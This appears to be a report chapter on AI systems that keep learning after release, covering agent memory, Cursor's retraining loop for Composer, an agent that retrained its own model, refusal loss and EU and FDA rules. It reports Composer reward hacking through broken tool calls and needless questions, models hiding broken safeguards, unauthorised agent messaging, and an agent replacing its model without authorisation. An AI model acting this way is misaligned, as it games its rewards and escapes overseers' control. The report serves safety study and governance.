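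The incident shows that goals can spread through text, but not that this spread permanently changes an agent. Activity on the board fell once many of the agents' runs had ended, and neither account reports an agent that kept the board's goals when it had no access to the messages. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model involved, so text was not the only cause, and the agents were probably inclined to cooperate before they read anything. METR's investigation did not cover how that inclination arose. The board itself lasted, so new agents could continue where earlier ones had stopped.

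### Why text may be the safer way to learn

Stored text is easier to inspect and undo than a change to the weights. A filter can check what an agent has kept as well as what it has seen. Deleting stored text also works, at least in experiments. The models that Shao and colleagues tested on misleading records all behaved safely without those records, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeed much less often once the evolved memory is removed.

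Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved text before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in their two simulations. Judging by its other scores, about half of its alarms were false, but a false alarm does little harm if the agent responds by answering without its memory. Warning the agent helps less. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

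Reading an agent's saved notes can miss the ones that lead to unsafe actions. A filter for malicious content would not flag a note about skipping confirmation, because nobody involved meant any harm. Even a careful reader might approve a note because it is narrow, but in the study by Liang and colleagues, the narrower notes led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79% against 86%).

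Deleting old material has had mixed results. The design that kept only recent text was among the safest in the office simulations, but *MemRiskBench* (2026) reports that, in tests on small open models, filtering by recency did worse than no filtering. Those tests also check whether an agent still obeys earlier prohibitions, which a recency filter may discard along with old secrets.

A log of every change can also fail to reveal a problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the standard an agent uses to accept changes may itself have shifted. If an agent has rewritten its rule for which notes are worth keeping, each note it then adds will pass the new rule.

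Memory also makes it easier to get around the filtering of pretraining data, because an agent could collect the filtered-out material over many sessions and save it. A malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. Because text is easy to copy, an agent whose personality and experience are stored in a few files could reproduce itself by copying them, without anyone having to steal the model's weights.

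An assessor can test for some of this before release by letting the model do harmless work, keep its own notes and then face a dangerous task. After a single repair session, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each hid more than half of the broken safeguards. Opus 4.7 hid 11% after one session but 70% after five, while Opus 4.8 hid 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. A short trial would have made both Opus models look safe, and assessors can't easily recreate the months of connected experience that a real agent would build up.

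The continual-learning series says it is plausible that readable, limited memories will be good enough for most office work, and predicts that developers will prefer them if so. It expresses more doubt about the hardest research, where an agent may have to learn whole new fields. That may require changing the model's weights during use, in which case there would be no memory file to read or delete.

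## Composer and a self-retraining agent: weights that change in service

Some systems also change a model's weights while people are using it, which notes and files don't do. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, began issuing retrained versions of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. That September, the AI security company Irregular described an agent that, without being asked, retrained and replaced the model it was running on.

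### From users' reactions to new weights

Composer works inside Cursor's code editor. A user describes a change, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code through tool calls, which are written requests that the editor carries out. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, by training it on more code and then using reinforcement learning on simulated programming jobs. Its score on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.

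In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues recommend training on real sessions as well as simulated ones, because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. Cursor had first used this method for Tab, its autocomplete feature.

Each cycle starts with customers using the current version of Composer. Cursor's software records how they respond and converts billions of tokens from their sessions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula, but Cursor measures, among other things, whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A training program then adjusts all the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new version and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it to customers, and the cycle repeats.

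The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained also produced the data. Feedback on last month's version would partly concern habits the current version no longer has, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data makes it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. User feedback is also noisy, so each update needs a lot of it.

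Each version of Composer is frozen while it is in use, so it does not learn during a conversation. Anything the company's training extracts from one customer's session reaches all customers in a later version. At one version every five hours, the company could release 34 in a week, so an outside group that spent a week testing Composer would be reporting on a model that customers no longer had.

At any moment, most customers get the same weights, but that may change because Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. Two customers could then get different behaviour from the same product on the same day, and evaluators would learn little about one version from testing the other.

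### What the A/B test measured

Cursor A/B tested its retrained Composer 1.5 among customers who used Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. It gave two groups of these customers different versions of the product at the same time and compared the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

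The gains are modest, and without the starting rates it is hard to say how much they matter to a typical user. They also don't show whether Composer became a better programmer. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. Users then keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model stops attempting the risky edits, users keep 72 out of 80, and the rate rises from 80% to 90% though the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues don't report that this explains their result, but Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits.

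### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Composer learned to do this in two ways.

In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had written an invalid tool call, probably because such examples looked useless. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

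Ordinary training could produce the habit of making broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Suppose that on some hard kind of task, 1% of attempts succeed, 89% fail in the usual way and 10% contain a broken call. Training makes the usual failures less likely but discards the attempts with broken calls, so it neither rewards nor penalizes them. If three updates in a row each halve the weight of the usual failures relative to everything else, 45% of attempts will contain a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed it.

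The second habit was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher, even when no clarification is needed.

Cursor couldn't penalise all questions, because Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous. But however rarely Composer edited, the reward never began to favour editing again. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward function until it stabilised.

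In both cases, Composer's propensities changed but its capabilities probably did not, since it could still write a valid call or a risky edit. Each habit came from a detail of the reward that had seemed harmless.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who wants working code will notice and complain, so each hack serves as a bug report on the training system. This argument is reasonable for faults that users can see, but users will keep an edit with a hidden security flaw just as long as a sound one, and it may earn the same reward. As emergent misalignment shows, training on flawed code can also change a model's behaviour far beyond programming, where complaints would be even less likely to reach the people who design the rewards.

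### What the tests before each release covered

Jackson and colleagues name CursorBench as one of the tests each new version has to pass. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own sessions with an agent. The requests are short (a median of 390 characters), but the solutions are long (a median of 181 changed lines). In one task, the model gets a brief complaint about a misleading error message and has to use server logs full of irrelevant warnings to trace the message to a fault in a tool that converts the code.

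Cursor also tests how Composer behaves towards its user. The tests check how it handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions and reacts to an interruption, how good its code and comments are, and whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that had almost stopped editing would do very well on the last test, which may be one reason the drop in editing showed up in monitoring.

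These tests measure quality. The main text of the Composer 2 report describes no tests of whether the model had become more willing to write malicious software or expose a customer's passwords, though Cursor may run such tests without describing them. Even so, five hours is too short for an assessment like the one OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss, which included expert baselines and outside reviewers.

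A quick check can miss problems, as OpenAI found in April 2025 after it released an update to GPT-4o. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The usual tests and the A/B tests looked good, but the new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. The ratings were part of the problem, because users had liked the answers when they saw them one at a time.

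Cursor's loop has the same imbalance. The company has so many customers that it can detect a 2% or 3% change in what they keep or complain about, and it trains directly on their reactions. Anything users don't react to is checked only by the test before release, which looks for significant regressions from one version to the next and could miss a series of small ones.

### Composer after the sale to SpaceX

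SpaceX now owns Cursor, and the two companies' models have begun to merge. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first model that SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). At the end of November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it kept the agent harness that had made Cursor popular, but *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes the architecture as rebuilt, with more agents working in parallel.

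It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Neither company seems to have said publicly, and the harness could stay in place while a different model runs inside it. The loop does not depend on Composer, so SpaceX could apply it to a Grok model, but it would have to adapt the method to longer jobs. Composer's users typically responded within an hour, whereas someone who leaves several agents working in the background may not check the result until much later. Jackson and colleagues expected this change and thought the feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

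### An agent that replaced its own model

Cursor's engineers chose to retrain Composer and decided what to reward. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which an agent made these decisions itself.

Irregular set up a system of a kind that companies increasingly run on their own computers, in which one open-weight model does several jobs. One copy of the model powered an application that turned plain requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented. For instance, a request to add a column showing each rating minus 1.09 should have produced

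`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

A second copy powered a coding agent whose job was to maintain the application. Both copies loaded their weights from the same file. The application scored 0% on a set of test queries, as expected, since the language was invented.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, some tests, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced it with the new version. From then on, the application and every new copy of the agent ran on the new weights.

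Agents were much more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and much less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. Adding a kelp manual to the application's prompt, for example, might have been enough for a model that learns well from its context, and anyone could later have read or deleted the manual.

The agent's ability also mattered. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Irregular found that they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it, which is unsurprising because the update has many stages. An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages, say collecting examples, training, testing and installing the new model, would finish about 41% of the time. Agents that are better at long tasks will presumably finish more often.

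The retraining also had side effects. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both effects spread to every service and agent that used the shared weights, including those unrelated to kelp.

If the repair worked, it would probably count as a capability gain, because the model could not have learned an invented language beforehand. The lost refusal is a change in propensity. A test of the application would reveal only the capability gain, since the test consists of kelp queries.

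The experiment shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would happen in a real company. Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training software and the means of deployment, and had chosen a problem for which training was a sensible solution. A human engineer with the same tools and instructions might have done the same. An agent that runs on a commercial model through the developer's servers can't retrain that model this way, because it has no access to the weights.

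Still, a human engineer would normally need approval before putting a new model into service. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate, yet together produce a lasting change that nobody authorised. It recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how someone evaluates and approves the result. The second control is needed even when the agent is allowed to modify the model, because the agent that chose the training data may not know what else the training changed.

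### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill as it learned the second.

A network with only two weights can show why. Its output is

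y = a·x₁ + b·x₂

The old question has the inputs (1, 1) and the right answer 2. The new question has the inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 3. At the start, a and b are both 1, so the network gets the old question right and the new one wrong.

| | a | b | Answer to old question (should be 2) | Answer to new question (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new question only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
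| After training on both questions | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new question raises a to 3. It doesn't change b, because the second input is zero, so b has no effect on the answer. But the old question also uses a, so its answer is now wrong. The last row shows that the network can have both skills at once. Training didn't find that solution because the old question was missing from the data, so the training loss didn't include the growing error on it.

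One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, which researchers call replay. Another is to penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. In the example, penalising changes to both weights equally, and as strongly as the error itself, would stop a at 2. The network would then wrongly answer 3 to the old question and 2 to the new one. Replay does better here, but the developer must know which old skills need protecting and have examples of them.

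The effect can be severe in language models too. In 2023, Xiao Wang and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2 on a series of different tasks as part of their TRACE benchmark, and its accuracy on school mathematics questions fell from 28.8% to 2%. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on written examples. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported this in 2025, and their explanation was that a model trained on its own outputs tends to find solutions close to its existing behaviour. That is encouraging for Cursor's loop, which trains Composer on its own recent sessions.

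### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so new training can damage them just as it can damage arithmetic. Refusals are probably more vulnerable than most skills.

One is that ordinary work rarely uses them. A programmer's requests to Composer draw on its knowledge of code all day, so a decline in that knowledge would soon raise the error measured in training. Very few of those requests call for a refusal, so refusals can get worse without raising the measured error, as with the old question in the example.

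The rewards may also weaken refusals. Nearly every well-received example in such data shows the model doing what the user asked, which can strengthen a general tendency to comply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used, harmless instruction datasets and found that both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards. The effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples, but it was unintended. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, refusals are also fragile because a model learns them from comparatively little data.

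The usual safeguards protect a model's refusals only if its training includes harmful requests. Composer 2's training, for instance, includes a KL-divergence penalty, but this compares the old and new versions only on sessions that come up in training. It therefore does little to preserve the model's behavior on requests that almost never appear there.

A model that stops refusing harmful requests can usually still recognise them and write a polite refusal, but it has become less likely to do so. "Forgetting" may therefore be a misleading word for this change, which a modest amount of further training may reverse. A tester can detect the change by rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests after every update. This is quick enough for a five-hour cycle, though it covers only the requests in the set.

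### Research on learning during use

Composer's updates are still training runs by a company, but they happen much more often. Several research methods aim for something closer to a model that learns by itself. They differ mainly in how long the learning lasts.

The test-time training that did well on ARC-AGI-1 usually changes only a small set of extra weights, which the system throws away before the next puzzle. This avoids catastrophic forgetting, but it also means the system doesn't improve from one puzzle to the next.

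In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (self-adapting language models) to make a model's learning last. In one experiment, a model reads a passage, writes study notes on it and trains on them, then answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write better training material. When it trained on one passage at a time, it answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage without notes. But when it learned several passages in sequence, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

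Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, proposed changing the model's design. They compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model can remember what is in its context and what it learned in training, but nothing in the context is added to what it learned in training. The researchers describe one part of the model as updating with every token and the other as never updating after training.

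Their alternative has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. One block might change every few dozen tokens, another every few thousand and a third even less often. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones retain more, so a fast block may partly recover lost information from a slower one. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called HOPE this way and added a component that learns how to update itself. They report promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and handling long texts, and present the work as a proof of concept. These tests don't show how HOPE's behaviour would hold up after months with real users, who might also try to teach it something harmful.

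Other researchers have let models edit weights directly, without any training. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, recounts an experiment by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra found a fault that made a small Qwen model's reasoning loop. Astra changed about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of this gain looks like elicitation, because a model that stops looping can use mathematics it already knew. Critics whom Willison cites object that the paper mixes two abilities, reading raw weights and running code to improve a model, and that Astra took the same steps a human researcher would. The experiment still suggests that the size of a change to the weights is a poor predictor of its effect.

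*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes sessions in which a model edits its own weights, and tests whether a model can repair a damaged copy of itself. These are deliberate self-repair sessions, though, and the model doesn't learn from its users.

Some systems change both a model's weights and its harness, the software around it. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) describes one called SIA, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the work of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b and updates the agent's harness and weights. SIA's developers report that combining the two kinds of change produced gains that neither produced alone. This gives assessors of open models another reason to test retraining and better harnesses together.

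*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing the next ones. It finds no proof so far of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement, and names independent validation as one of the main obstacles.

### Do the leading models learn this way?

As of early December 2026, no leading general-purpose model appears to update its weights from live use, and no major developer has announced that its main model does. In recent work, researchers also assume that weights stay frozen. In 2025, for example, Behrouz and colleagues described language models as largely static after release.

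Even work on self-improvement often doesn't change the weights. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) describes a way for agents to improve their own harness around a frozen model. The method raised scores by up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to guide the changes and by up to 4.7 on other benchmarks, so learning outside the weights can also be narrower than it first appears.

The evidence can't rule out an exception. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the weights without telling anyone, and customers would find it hard to tell whether a change in behavior came from new weights, a new instruction or ordinary randomness. Developers may also train later versions on their customers' conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and if the interval between versions keeps shrinking, releasing new versions will come to differ from continual learning only in degree.

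Programming was a natural place to start because programmers can run the code, usually find out quickly whether it works, and delete it if it doesn't. Someone who asks a general-purpose model about a contract or a symptom may never learn whether the answer was right, and may rate a reassuring answer above a correct one. A loop like Cursor's would then train the model to be reassuring, and could update it several times a day.

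## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

Regulators have long dealt with products that change after sale, such as a rebuilt machine or a medical device with new software. They usually define which changes are large enough to need a new assessment. The EU's AI Act does this for AI systems with a specific high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it relies mainly on requiring developers to keep assessing the risks.

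### Substantial modification

The Act's high-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, and systems with uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself.

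Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the company did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. But the company may not have to repeat the whole assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, general EU guidance on product rules lets companies reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

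A system that learns from use changes all the time, so the Act makes an exception. Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, such changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool plans to retrain it every month on recent applications. The provider commits to keeping the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates below three percentage points, and shows that its method can do so. A retrained version needs no new assessment if the gap is two points, but a ten-point gap is outside the plan.

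CERRE describes harder cases with a similar tool, which a retailer uses to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the modification is probably substantial. This is less clear if the retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or if the vendor replaces the tool's language model with a newer one. Either change can affect who gets an interview.

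The more broadly the provider wrote the original assessment, the more later changes it covers. Small updates can also add up. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, generally favours leaving routine updates alone. But it suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act's rules for general-purpose models, could periodically check whether a series of updates has become substantial.

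The rule also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one company's system to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second company's system monitors patients on the ward, and its alarm threshold depends on that estimate. The first company recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the change probably requires no new assessment. Nobody has modified the ward system, but it now receives a different pattern of estimates from the one in its tests, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

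These rules don't apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an amending regulation moved the deadline for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028. The Commission was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

### Approving changes in advance

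The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical AI get later changes approved in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can include a plan for such changes in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and check them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

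For example, the maker of software that looks for nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of the training data. The maker would release a version only if it found at least 94% of the nodules and raised no more false alarms than before. A version that also diagnosed pneumonia would be outside the plan.

This works because the software does one task and doctors can usually establish the right answer. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Its developer could plan to train it on programmers' reactions, but couldn't list everything else the training might change, as emergent misalignment shows. Some users will also try to make a general-purpose model do harm, which few users of a lung scanner would attempt.

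Frequent updates make the problem worse. Suppose one update in 20 does some hidden harm, and the developer's test catches 95% of the harmful ones. A harmful update would get through about once a century if the developer released four updates a year, but about four times a year if it released one every five hours.

A plan for a general-purpose model could at least set outer limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", under which a model that moves too far from its evaluated state automatically goes back for testing. It also suggests logging what each update taught the model, and building models with separate parts for safety behaviour and for learning. It doesn't describe any of these ideas as fully developed. One difficulty is measuring how far a model has moved. A limit on how much the weights may change could miss a large change in performance, like the one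 GPT-6 Astra produced in a small Qwen model by editing very few weights.

### When a modified general-purpose model counts as new

A general-purpose model does not undergo a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a later one with. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) therefore treat it as the same model from the start of its main pretraining run, however often its provider retrains it. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

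Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

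Very little fine-tuning uses close to a third of the original training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the size unchanged, so the modifier would need about a third as much data as the original training to reach the threshold. If each of the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment had 500 tokens, they would total 3 million. A third of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run is 5 trillion, over a million times as much. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

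The criterion is easy to apply but would miss emergent misalignment. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has looked at measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing a model's scores or individual answers before and after a modification. This is closer to what the Act is concerned with, but the result would depend on the testers' choice of questions.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service may not count as the modifier. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests a developer would usually remain responsible for a model that learned from customers while running on the developer's servers.

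### Duties to reassess

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more detailed duties for models with systemic risk. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and listing the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

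The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. This could be further training or access to new tools, if either materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. It could also be a serious incident or a better method of testing. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full reassessment before releasing the changed model. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after becoming aware of the problem.

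For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or safer. To claim the last exemption, the company must show that the model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any difference between the two models that is likely to increase the risk. A model with emergent misalignment might qualify if nobody had asked it the questions that reveal the misalignment.

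Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets itself, such as after a certain amount of time or training. It monitors the model in use and gives some outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues also cover later improvements in elicitation. The company's testers must be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the company must leave a safety margin for gains after the assessment and for abilities the testers missed. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It might have to be very large, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3, which improved greatly with better harnesses alone.

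The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

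### Developers' own triggers

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks describing how they would test more capable models and reduce their risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Some early versions set numerical triggers for new tests based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Framework | When to test again |
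|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | when effective compute more than doubles |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | every sixfold increase, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |

Two of these frameworks also took possible later gains into account. Google DeepMind planned tests that would give a warning some way before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic planned to forecast whether further training and elicitation would raise a model's results before the next full round of tests.

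All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so these figures show their first approach and may not match their current commitments. But all three signed the Code in 2025, and it requires signatories to describe and justify their trigger points in their frameworks.

### A model retrained every five hours

Suppose a company updates a leading general-purpose model the way Cursor updated Composer, releasing a new version every five hours. The company has signed the Code, and the model poses systemic risk and is one of the company's most capable. Another company has built a recruitment tool on the model.

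| Duty | Would a single update trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Treat the result as a new model | No, because the provider did the training itself |
| Assess risks and monitor use | Applies all the time |
| Run lighter tests | Only at a trigger point the company has set |
| Reassess fully before release | Only if the model's risks or behaviour change materially |
| Update the report every six months | No, but the deadline comes after roughly 880 updates |
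| Report a serious incident | Only if one occurs |
| Carry out a new conformity assessment of the recruitment tool (from December 2027) | Not if the tool's provider planned for such updates and they stay within its limits |

The duty to reassess before release is the hardest to apply, because five hours of feedback will rarely make a material difference. The duty depends on whether the explanation in the company's report still holds, and that explanation is about the version the company assessed. A better reading is therefore that the company must compare each new version with the assessed one. If it compared each version only with the previous one, it might never have to reassess the model except at the six-month deadline. On this reading, if an update makes the total change material, the company must complete a full assessment before releasing it.

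Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company would normally release about 134 versions in that time. It could avoid such a long freeze by keeping the model close to the assessed version, which would be good for safety. But it could also avoid one, with no benefit to safety, by being slow to call a change material.

Compute triggers like those in the early company frameworks would rarely help, because each update adds very little training. More frequent testing is risky because a model that learns from live use may also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns. The Code bars signatories from training on outside evaluators' test sessions without permission, so they would have to keep those sessions out of their feedback data.

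The maker of the recruitment tool would have a problem too, because it couldn't properly test 34 versions a week. CERRE notes that the Act contains little about how companies should tell each other about modifications. The maker's simplest protection would be a contract for a version that doesn't change.

### Are the rules ready for models that learn from each user?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that regulation is poorly prepared for models that learn from each user. Thresholds based on training compute, such as those in the AI Act and California's SB 53, become less reliable if a model can gain abilities after release. Audits before release have the same weakness. Some lawyers prefer to regulate a developer's practices instead of each model, but that also works less well if models change in important ways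 while customers are using them.

Liability is also difficult to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and probably couldn't have tested for it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously, which could threaten users' privacy, or to limit how models may learn. He acknowledges that all this is speculative, because no leading general-purpose model learned this way when he wrote, which still appears to be true.

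EU law already addresses part of this argument. Providers must assess systemic risk for as long as the model is on the market, and under the Code a change in the model's propensities may be a reason to reassess. CERRE makes a similar point about high-risk systems, which providers must monitor after sale whether or not an update counts as substantial. These duties suit a company like Cursor, which trains every version itself and can test each one before releasing it to customers.

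They also partly answer the insurance example. The Act treats the tool as high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices for life or health insurance. From December 2027, the software company would then have to plan for the tool's learning and monitor it after sale. But if the tool learned something outside the plan, that could count as a substantial modification, and the Act makes whoever carries out such a modification the new provider. The Act doesn't clearly rule out treating an insurance agent as a provider for using the product normally, though that would be odd.

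The argument is strongest for copies that the developer can't observe. A developer can log and test customers' versions on its own servers, but not weights that customers have downloaded. CERRE notes that even companies that sell access to a model over the internet may see little of how customers use it. A customer whose copy learns a little every day would almost certainly never reach a third of the original training compute, so the customer would not take on the duties of a model provider. The Code requires a developer to act on material changes but specifies no method for detecting them across thousands of copies that have each learned something different.

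## A proposal to test how systems change instead of testing one version

In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to assess systems whose copies each learn from different users. Evaluators would let a system learn for a long time before its release, record how its behaviour changes, and use those records to predict how copies in real use will change.

### State, profile and trajectory

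Imagine an assistant that answers messages for a medical practice and keeps learning as it works. The internal state z that Pacchiardi and colleagues use to describe such a system covers the conversation so far, saved notes and weights. After each exchange, the state changes:

z_new = U(z, x, y, r)

Here x is the message, y the assistant's reply, r any feedback on it, and U the system's way of learning.

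The state is too large to assess directly, and its parts differ from one system to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a behavioural profile, a set of scores for capabilities and propensities. Psychologists similarly describe people by fairly stable traits instead of listing everything that has happened to them. The assistant might score 80 out of 100 for understanding test results and 95 for keeping patients' details private. Its trajectory is how these scores change over time.

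The profile leaves out particular facts the system has learned and the tools it may use. Both matter because an assistant can do more damage once it has a password or can order drugs, even if its scores haven't changed.

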